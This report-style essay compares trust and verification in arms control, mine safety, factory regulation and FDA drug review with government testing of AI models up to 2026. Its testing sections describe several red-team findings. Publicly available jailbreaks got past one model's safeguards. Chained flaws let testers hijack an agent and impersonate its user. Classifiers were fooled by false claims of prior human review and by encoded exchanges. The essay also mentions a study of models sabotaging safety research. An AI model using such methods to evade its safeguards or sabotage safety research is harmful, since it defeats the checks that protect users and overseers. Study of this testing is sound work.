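Scholz's regulator eventually finds out whether the firm complied. Often it can do so only by getting access that the other side considers dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled this problem with two states, one of which could secretly build weapons while the other watches. With the letters changed for simplicity, the watched state will keep to a deal if

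w × [a + m(1 − a)] × V ≥ (w × a × G) − k

Here w is again the weight on the next round, a is the chance that an attempt to build the weapon succeeds in one round, and m is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. V is the value that a deal creates for the two sides together, G is what the weapon would be worth to the cheater compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, since the deal ends if the attempt succeeds, which everyone will notice, or if monitoring catches it first. The right side is the cheater's expected gain.

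If w = 0.9, a = 0.3, V = 3, G = 6 and k = 0.1, monitoring must catch at least 38% of unfinished attempts. If the state could build the weapon a little faster (a = 0.4), the minimum rises to 60%.

The access that raises m may also show the inspecting state where the other is weak. At some point, the inspecting state would gain more by attacking or arming itself than by keeping the deal. If it reaches that point when m is 50%, a deal is possible in the first example, with m between 38% and 50%, but impossible in the second, even though a deal would leave both sides better off.

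Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They did not limit aircraft or armies, because checking these would have required inspections, and the British feared that inspectors would discover how badly prepared Britain was. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides eventually settled on continuous inspection of one production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one.

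Iraq is their most troubling case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman, relying on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors because he feared for his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials drew the same inference from silence as the buyers in Grossman and Milgrom's model, but disclosure carried serious risks for Iraq, and the inference was wrong.

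One solution is an outside monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. The managed access rules of the chemical weapons treaty partly achieve this. It works only if both sides trust the monitor to be impartial and keep secrets. Politics may matter as much as technology. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argued that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can prompt rivals who expect deception to risk a deal with intensive verification.

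The model fits labs imperfectly because a government can force a lab by law to admit inspectors, whereas no state can easily do this to another. But the lab can still decide how much to write down and how helpful to be, and it may have reason for fear if the government is also its customer or supports a competitor.

### Knowing how close rivals are

Information that reaches competitors can do harm even if no government misuses it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 working paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team does not mind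 a rival winning safely and 1 if a rival's safe win would be as bad for the team as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead by d, the leader can take precautions only up to a level of d/e, where e is the enmity between teams and a level of 1 means every precaution. If it took more, the runner-up would have reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 40%, and a leader whose lead is at least as large as e takes every precaution. Knowing the gap therefore reduces the danger when the gap is wide, but Armstrong and colleagues found that, averaged over all possible gaps, the danger grew as teams learned more about one another's skill, and even about their own.

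The model leaves out customers, regulators and any commercial advantage from being safe, so its percentages mean little. It does suggest that a government should be careful about who it shares test results with. Results that stay with a regulator cannot speed up a race, but they could if they leaked to a lab that was slightly behind or ahead.

### Australian mines after the Gretley disaster

In 1996, four men at the Gretley coal mine in New South Wales broke through into old, flooded tunnels and drowned. The operators had relied on government plans of the old workings that a judge later called seriously deficient. The courts still convicted two companies and two managers. The state's mines inspectors, who had almost never prosecuted anyone, came under strong political pressure to change. *Regulation and the Role of Trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) compared the inspectorate before and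 after the disaster.

In the seven years before Gretley, 33 people died in the state's coal mines and no prosecution followed. Gunningham had studied the inspectorate in the 1980s and found that it routinely warned the managers of an asbestos mine before inspections, which let them clean up and hide the worst violations. Inspectors and managers had excellent relations, and workers at the mine later died of asbestos disease. Scholz's model predicts this result when a regulator is flexible with everyone.

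After the disaster the government set up an investigations unit staffed mainly by former police officers. By August 2008 it had won 33 prosecutions under a policy introduced in 1999. Gunningham and Sinclair conducted 151 interviews at 13 mines owned by three companies, with about as many managers as workers. They also interviewed corporate executives, ten inspectors and eight union officials.

Managers most resented that careful people could face prosecution after an accident. They also said that the department had broken informal assurances, such as one that it would approve a certain type of diesel equipment. Some inspectors, they said, had repeated private conversations in official letters. Inspectors were just as suspicious of senior management. One said, "I wouldn't trust them as far as you could kick them", and several thought companies designed their safety audits to make the mines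 look better than they were.

Gunningham and Sinclair concluded that companies had begun to withhold information and that fear of prosecution was hindering the companies' own accident investigations. Corporate managers, most of the inspectors and most of the people interviewed at the mines agreed that the loss of trust was seriously harming safety work. Managers had an obvious interest in saying so, and a coal industry research programme helped to pay for the study. The inspectors' agreement is more persuasive, since they had no reason to make excuses for the companies.

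The findings fit the disclosure model, because firms told inspectors less once they expected the information to hurt them. They also fit Scholz's prediction about a crackdown on everyone. But Gunningham and Sinclair found no credible statistics on whether mines became more or less dangerous. Injury records from before Gretley were too poor, and deaths were too few to show a trend.

A comparison between states does not settle the matter either. *The Current State of Prosecution* (Seymour, 2009) counted 30 mining deaths in New South Wales from 2000 to 2008, and 29 incidents that led to prosecutions. Western Australia had 42 deaths and three such incidents, and Queensland had 26 deaths and 11 such incidents. These are totals rather than rates, and the states' mining industries differ in type and size.

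The interviews also did not show that inspectors should stop prosecuting. One inspector spent a long time urging a mine to deal with a series of similar incidents, without success, and then called in the investigations unit, a response much like tit for tat. In *Prosecution for OHS Offences*, Gunningham (2007) had already argued for a middle path on prosecution in the state's mines.

### Consulting Vietnamese factories

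Interviews cannot easily separate the effect of trust from everything else that changed after a disaster. An experiment can, and Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, ran one in northern Vietnam. The labour ministry was drafting a rule on hazardous chemicals that covered matters such as the storage of materials, fire signs and washing facilities. Working with a business association close to the government, Malesky and Taussig randomly divided 1,200 firms into three groups in late 2014:

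- 388 firms watched a video about the association's general efforts to collect the views of business.
- 295 firms received the draft rule and watched a video explaining what it would require.
- 517 firms received the same information, and interviewers also asked for their opinions of the draft.

About 13 months later the association offered every firm a free visit from a chemical safety expert, who would give advice and judge whether the factory met the new rule. The experts did not know what the experiment was testing. About 30% of the firms in each group dropped out before this stage, some because they had closed or moved.

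In both rounds, interviewers asked whether regulators knew enough about the industry to do their job. The share of firms that said yes rose by 24 percentage points among those consulted for their opinions and by 17 points among the others. Consulted firms were also 8% to 10% more likely to let the expert onto the factory floor. If every firm that refused a visit is counted as breaking the rule, compliance was 42% among consulted firms and 36% in the first group. That assumption is harsh, but consulted firms still have the higher compliance rate as long as firms that refused were no more than half as likely to comply as firms that agreed.

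Advance information did not explain the difference. Better rules did not either, because the firms' comments led to few changes in the draft. Only 28% of the consulted firms made comments specific enough to be useful, and the effect on compliance was larger when Malesky and Taussig excluded those firms.

None of the models predicts this. Consultation did not change what a firm would gain by evading the rule or what would happen if it got caught, so a purely selfish firm should have ignored it. Firms' greater willingness to admit the expert does fit the idea that a firm with confidence in a regulator expects to lose less by being open. Still, the experts came to give advice, and a firm might be less willing to admit a visitor who could fine it. The result also has the unattractive implication that a government could gain compliance by asking for opinions and then disregarding them. The experiment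 covered only one rule, so it does not show how long firms would keep complying if a government did that.

### Random inspections in California

Surprise and coercion can also improve safety. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected from lists of those in dangerous industries. In a 2012 paper, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

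Much of the improvement after inspections was probably real. Some employers might have reported fewer injuries instead of preventing them, but minor injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding those would not have lowered costs by as much as a quarter.

The results support the stricter half of Scholz's argument and show that inspectors can make workplaces safer without first winning the trust of the people they inspect. They don't contradict the Australian interviews, because a Californian inspector could see unguarded machinery without much help, while a mines inspector depended on managers to report near misses underground. The Californian employers also had few secrets that an inspector could misuse, so the conflict Coe and Vaynman described hardly arose.

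### Deadlines for drug reviews

Pressure to avoid delay can weaken a safety review. After complaints that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was too slow, Congress passed a law in 1992 under which drug companies paid fees and the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. The first targets were 12 months for an ordinary application and six for an urgent one. Approvals began to bunch just before the deadlines.

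Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined in 2008 what happened to new drugs after approval. Drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into trouble than similar drugs it had approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
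| The FDA's most serious type of warning label | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs had such problems, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. In a 2012 analysis, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Some reviewers may have hurried to meet it. Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they might be approved near the deadline and later cause problems whatever the agency did. The comparison makes this less likely because it included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer to review.

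The only distrust in this case came at the start, when the industry doubted that the FDA's slowness served any purpose. The deadlines got drugs to patients sooner, including some who would otherwise have suffered or died waiting. Carpenter and colleagues measured only the harm from haste, so their results are not enough to judge whether the deadlines were a mistake.

### From ordinary firms to AI labs

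The Australian mines resemble AI labs more closely than the other workplaces do. Inspectors visited most sizeable mines about every six weeks, and Gunningham and Sinclair argued that trust matters most when a regulator and a firm deal with each other that often. The companies also held much of the important knowledge. Most of the Vietnamese firms were small and had little contact with the people who wrote the rules. A year after the first visits, only 20% of the firms in the first group had heard of the draft. Large AI companies follow new legislation closely and employ lobbyists, so a request for their opinion is unlikely to impress them as much.

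California's results are hard to transfer to AI labs for a different reason. Ordinary injuries are common enough that if inspections prevent one in ten, the effect will show up in a sample of 818 workplaces. Nobody could detect a similar reduction in the risk of a rare catastrophe among a few labs. Gunningham and Sinclair warned that even in mining, injury rates may be poor predictors of rare disasters. A lab's record on minor incidents may likewise be a poor guide to the risks that worry governments most.

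A regulator with only a few firms to watch can get to know each of them and find out sooner if one has cheated. But the firms can also agree to resist together. Scholz expected this to be most likely when an agency oversees a single, well-organised industry, and thought such firms could bargain for a lower standard. A threat to be strict is also less believable if the government depends on the lab's products. A lab whose leaders believe that the next model or two will decide who wins the market will care little about its relations with an inspector five years from now, so its w would be low and tit for tat might not keep it honest.

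Drug review is the closest parallel to pre-deployment testing of AI models, since in both cases officials examine a product whose maker loses money while it waits. The FDA has reviewed hundreds of new drugs, and problems that appeared years after approval suggested that its deadlines were doing harm. Testers of frontier models have far fewer cases to learn from, and a lab may replace a model before anyone discovers what a hurried test missed.

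## Voluntary commitments and government testing of AI, 2018 to May 2026

The AI labs that let American and British officials test their models from 2023 onwards did so voluntarily. The officials could ask for access and report what they found, and the labs decided how to respond. Drug companies, by contrast, have to wait for the FDA's decision before selling a new drug.

### Google and Project Maven

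In 2017 the US Defense Department began Project Maven, which used AI to identify people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied some of the software and said the work was not for weapons. In the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, partly because they expected the military to later use the technology to choose targets. That June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

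Google withheld its work from a single customer, the Pentagon, which continued the project with other contractors. Google kept its ban on weapons work until February 2025. Employees objected partly out of distrust, since many did not believe the military would stick to the narrow use it had described. But the letter's main argument was that Google should not be in the business of war, and people who think so would refuse the work even if the Pentagon kept all its promises.

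### Promises in London and Washington

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and agreed to let his officials test new models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described the bargaining that followed. Sunak announced "early or priority access" in June, before anyone had settled what the phrase meant. British officials asked for the models' weights. The labs refused because they had spent heavily on protecting the weights from theft, and other governments, not all of them democratic, would then want the same. The officials soon realised they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

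Some researchers on the government side worried that lab employees might watch the tests and then alter the model to hide unsafe behaviour. The labs agreed not to keep logs of the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. They could ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that gives expert help with one virus can probably do so with a dangerous one. Chemical weapons inspectors use managed access in much the same way, though in the AI tests both sides had information to protect.

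Seven companies made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights. No one was assigned to check whether they kept these promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

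Sunak turned his testing team into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, when he hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The US Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, after an executive order from President Biden that autumn. The US institute opened in February 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). It could not block a release either.

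### Slow access in early 2024

At the Bletchley summit, Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). A few months later, *Politico* reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI its models before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, concluded in its newsletter that the companies' commitments seemed to have fallen through.

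That conclusion was hard to check because the companies had never published the terms of their promise. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* also reported that the institute would not say which models it had tested. The part about Google was probably right, since three people later told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release.

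MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, which drew on *Financial Times* reporting, said the labs wanted to know, among other things, how long the tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a risk. The government answered that it would share findings "as appropriate" and expected developers to act on them before launching. A lab might ask such questions because it distrusted the government or simply because it had a launch date to plan. If the *Politico* report was accurate, the result was weaker safety practice for a few months, since some models were released with less outside testing than Sunak had promised. This did not last long at Anthropic, which gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024.

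### The first joint tests

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute would get access to major new models before and after release. Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* pointed out that the memoranda were not legally binding.

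The two institutes first worked together on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges in the US institute's tests, slightly fewer than the best existing model. The US testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, and the British testers could also routinely get past them.

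Anthropic received these findings before it released the model, and they became public four weeks after the release. The decision to launch was defensible, because other companies' safeguards had the same weakness and the model was not much more dangerous than competing models. But the decision shows that a lab could receive a bad result from two governments and still launch.

In the second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, how the model compared with its rivals depended on which institute wrote the challenges. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 45% of the US institute's hacking challenges, given ten attempts at each, compared with 35% for the best rival. On the easier of the UK institute's two levels of challenges, o1 solved 79% and the best rival solved 90%. An official who saw only one set of results could have misjudged whether o1 was a step forward.

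### How a test runs

The details vary, but the two joint tests and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggest the following sequence:

1. The institute writes and reviews its tests before it gets the model, so that it can start at once. UK AISI gives each company and each test a code name, and only a named list of staff can see the details.
2. Shortly before the launch, the lab gives the testers access to a nearly finished version. It may also provide a helpful-only version, which lets them see what the model could do if its safeguards failed.
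3. The testers try some practice tasks, fix faults in their own software and run the full set. The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools, so the finished model might have scored higher.
4. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, and others measure how easily a user can get past the safeguards. Experts from other agencies may help. In the o1 test, staff from the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency read through the model's hacking attempts.
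5. The institute gives its findings to the lab, ideally before release.
6. The lab decides whether to change the model, postpone the launch or go ahead. The o1 report warned readers not to treat its results as a sign that the model was safe or fit to release.

UK AISI planned to begin with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including the report. Worrying results would lead to another week or two of manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks of testing by experts. If a lab plans to launch in ten days, UK AISI therefore has time only for the automated tests, in which it has low confidence. UK AISI has considered solving this by doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model.

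Much about these tests remains secret. NIST announced its agreements without stating a minimum testing period or a procedure for a model that does badly. UK AISI did not publish its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and TIME reported that the institute often does not disclose whether a company acted on its findings. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a successful jailbreak would help criminals. But it prevents outsiders from knowing how often the testers find serious problems or how often the labs fix them.

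Government testers have limited information about the models they test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI gets no information about how labs train their top models. Access also differs between companies. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage safety research, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), they could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. That reasoning can show why a model behaved as it did.

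### Safeguards that changed after testing

Government testing led labs to change their safeguards. The clearest examples come from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on 12 September 2025.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers had early access and later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. Combining these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent let them take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

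UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off for them the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI retrained some of its filters and closed gaps that had let harmful material through unchecked. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated methods to find a jailbreak that worked on every harmful question, and their attempts would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

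Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's classifiers, programs that check conversations for dangerous content. Testers got past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material. They also found a way to encode harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic redesigned the whole safeguard to deal with similar attacks, rather than blocking only that method.

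Both companies had an interest in making the partnerships look successful, but they described specific failures of their own products, and Xander Davies, who heads UK AISI's team of attackers, gave The Star a similar account of how labs respond. The public benefit is harder to judge. OpenAI noted that its testers had information and conditions that no real attacker would have, so criminals might never have found some of the flaws. The fixes also did not make the models secure. By May 2026 UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and Davies's team had recently needed only about six hours to get hacking advice out of the newest ChatGPT.

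Neither company mentioned postponing a launch because of a government test. Testing could still have affected timing, because a lab that expects two weeks of testing can build them into its schedule, and outsiders would not see a delay. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent did not delay the product, because they came to light through testing that CAISI continued after the release.

Google gave UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report on its models' abilities and risks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). Google had labelled the March version experimental and published safety information some weeks later. This suggests a hurried launch more than distrust of the British testers, who had examined Gemini Ultra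 the year before.

### How well companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 companies on the promises they made in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of them independently answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of answers, and the whole team discussed the others.

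The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The promise to share information produced very uneven results:

| What the company promised | Companies that showed they had done it |
|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
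| Take part in a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies passed the first test just by belonging to a consortium run by the US institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the last, because of their 2024 memoranda. These results probably understate how much companies told governments, since Google failed the last test even though it had let UK AISI examine Gemini Ultra. Companies get no credit under this method for information they share privately. The same problem affects scores for the promise to protect model weights, which averaged 17%, because a company may have good reasons not to describe its security publicly.

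Twelve companies also published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, setting out how they would handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unfairly high standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

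These scores measure what companies wrote, and a lab may do more or less than it writes. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes a broken promise hard to prove. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, which could let standards fall across the industry. Making the frameworks enforceable may not solve this, because it gives labs a reason to promise less. A California law, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large lab violates its own framework.

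### New names and the May 2026 agreements

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks and not work on bias or free speech. The American one became CAISI in June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the change and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told CAISI to test for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and help protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

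OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the American testers after the change of president, although Scholz's model of regulation suggests that firms will cooperate less if they expect an agency's policy to change with the government. The tests of ChatGPT Agent took place weeks after the renaming. One reason may be that the labs liked the new mission better. CAISI now tests the industry's products and also serves as its main contact in the government. The Atomic Energy Commission had similarly conflicting duties. CAISI's conflict is milder because it does not license anything, but an office meant to help an industry may find it harder to publish bad news about it.

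The British institute faces similar pressure because labs could withdraw their cooperation. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with labs and that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. The institute has more money than CAISI, its American counterpart. The Star put the British government's total backing at £360 million and CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million.

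On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would also let CAISI test their models before release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Labs often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies could take part in the evaluations. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers would not need to replace a dangerous virus with a harmless one.

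NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk took this to mean the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* took it to mean earlier deals with the three new partners. MeriTalk's reading is more likely because NIST referred to previously announced partnerships, and it had announced only the two from 2024.

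The three companies may have made the new agreements because they expected compulsory testing and wanted to volunteer while they could still negotiate the terms, not because they had come to trust the government. The day before the announcement, the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order on testing models before release, and President Trump issued an order in June.

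## Product delays in Europe and licensing in China, 2023 to August 2026

American and British testers could warn a lab about a dangerous model but could not block its release. European privacy authorities can order a company to stop using people's data, which may force a chatbot offline. In China, a public chatbot needs official approval before it launches.

### Products that reached Europe late

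Companies have mostly blamed two EU laws for delays. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what they may do with personal data, and national authorities enforce it. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to open their products to competitors. Neither law deals with hacking or biological weapons, the risks that government testers mainly look for.

| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Law cited | What changed meanwhile |
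|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Offline in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023 | GDPR | Privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of one's data |
| Google Bard | March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | GDPR | Clearer notices and a way to keep reviewers from reading conversations |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | GDPR | Text chat only, from a model not trained on EU users' data |
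| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | By April 2025 | DMA | Support for more languages |

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023) pointed out that the order did not ban ChatGPT itself. OpenAI took the service offline and refunded subscribers, according to iubenda, a company that sells privacy software. It had little choice, because it could hardly run accounts and answer questions without processing personal data. To have the order lifted, OpenAI had to explain how it used data and let people object, among other things, according to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). Brasseur (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before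 the deadline for meeting these conditions.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Google and Meta, which have their European headquarters in Dublin. In June 2023 Google was about to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU, but the commission had not seen any assessment of Bard's effect on privacy, according to Silicon Republic. Google paused the launch. According to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023), Google launched Bard on 13 July after making changes and promising a review three months later.

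The regulator therefore accounts for about one month of Bard's nearly four-month delay, because Google had not planned an EU launch before June. The July release also added languages and brought Bard to Brazil, according to CPO Magazine's *Google Bard Is Greenlit in Europe After Addressing EU Privacy Concerns*, so Google may have needed the earlier months for its own reasons.

The Irish commission, which regulates Meta, had less to do with the late arrival of the company's assistant, Meta AI, in Europe than Meta suggested. In June 2024 the commission asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Americans had by then been using Meta AI for almost nine months. Meta's *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024) said that without those posts the company could offer only a "second-rate experience" and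 so could not launch in Europe. The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features* reported that Meta still had not trained Meta AI on EU users' data when it launched there in March 2025, so the company could evidently launch without it. Britain, which kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU, had received Meta AI five months earlier, according to Euronews' *Meta rolls out AI tools in EU, despite previous regulatory problems* (2025).

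Ireland's Data Protection Commission delayed Meta's AI training by about 11 months. Its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) explains that the commission asked its European counterparts for a common opinion, which they issued in December 2024. Meta then gave people longer notice, made its objection form easier to use and improved its data filtering before training began on 27 May 2025.

Apple withheld Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from iPhone users in the EU, though no regulator had asked it to. Apple said the DMA might force it to compromise users' privacy and security, according to iMore's *Apple's biggest iOS 18 and macOS features including Apple Intelligence* (2024). Apple's different treatment of the Mac supports the claim that the law affected its decision. MacRumors' *When Is Apple Intelligence Launching in the European Union?* (2024) reported that Mac users in the EU were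 getting the features while iPhone users waited, and the DMA's duties for operating systems covered the iPhone but not the Mac. Tsai, in *Apple Intelligence Available in EU*, suspected that Apple really needed the time to add European languages. That may be part of the explanation, but it does not show why Apple gave the English version to Mac users but not to iPhone users in the same countries.

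In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software, and it gave no end date for the delay (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). Apple said the European Commission, the EU's executive, had rejected all its proposals, including one to launch Siri AI immediately and give rival assistants the same abilities over 18 months, through an intermediary program that would protect users' data. The Commission replied that Apple had wanted an exemption and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (The Straits Times, *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU*).

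Both accounts can be accurate, because the DMA allows Siri AI but attaches a condition that Apple refuses to meet. Apple's worry about hijacked assistants is reasonable. But Apple has also opposed many of the DMA's other rules, so it benefits if European customers blame the law for the features they are missing.

### The code of practice and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with dangerous models. Since August 2025, it has required companies to tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, but they do not need permission to release the model.

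Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to makers of the most advanced models, who are expected to send the Commission a report on a model's risks by the time it goes on the market. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not signed by July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do, so not signing is weak evidence of poor safety practice.

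For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained enforcement powers, which it can use in stages:

1. The office talks informally with the company. European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks its first tool of choice.
2. It sends a formal request for information. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine.
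3. If the answers are not enough, the office can demand access to the model and test it.
4. It can order the company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict the model's sale in the EU or withdraw it.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked some companies, including makers of the most advanced models, about safety, security and outside testing. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

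The AI Office may use its powers sparingly for reasons unrelated to trust, such as limited staff and US pressure. Soares reported that the office had 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the DMA.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations. European officials wanted to use it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had similar tools, but the European Commission spent weeks asking for access without success. In May Anthropic also declined a hearing at the European Parliament, citing short notice, while OpenAI offered the Commission access to its latest model (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to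 new model*).

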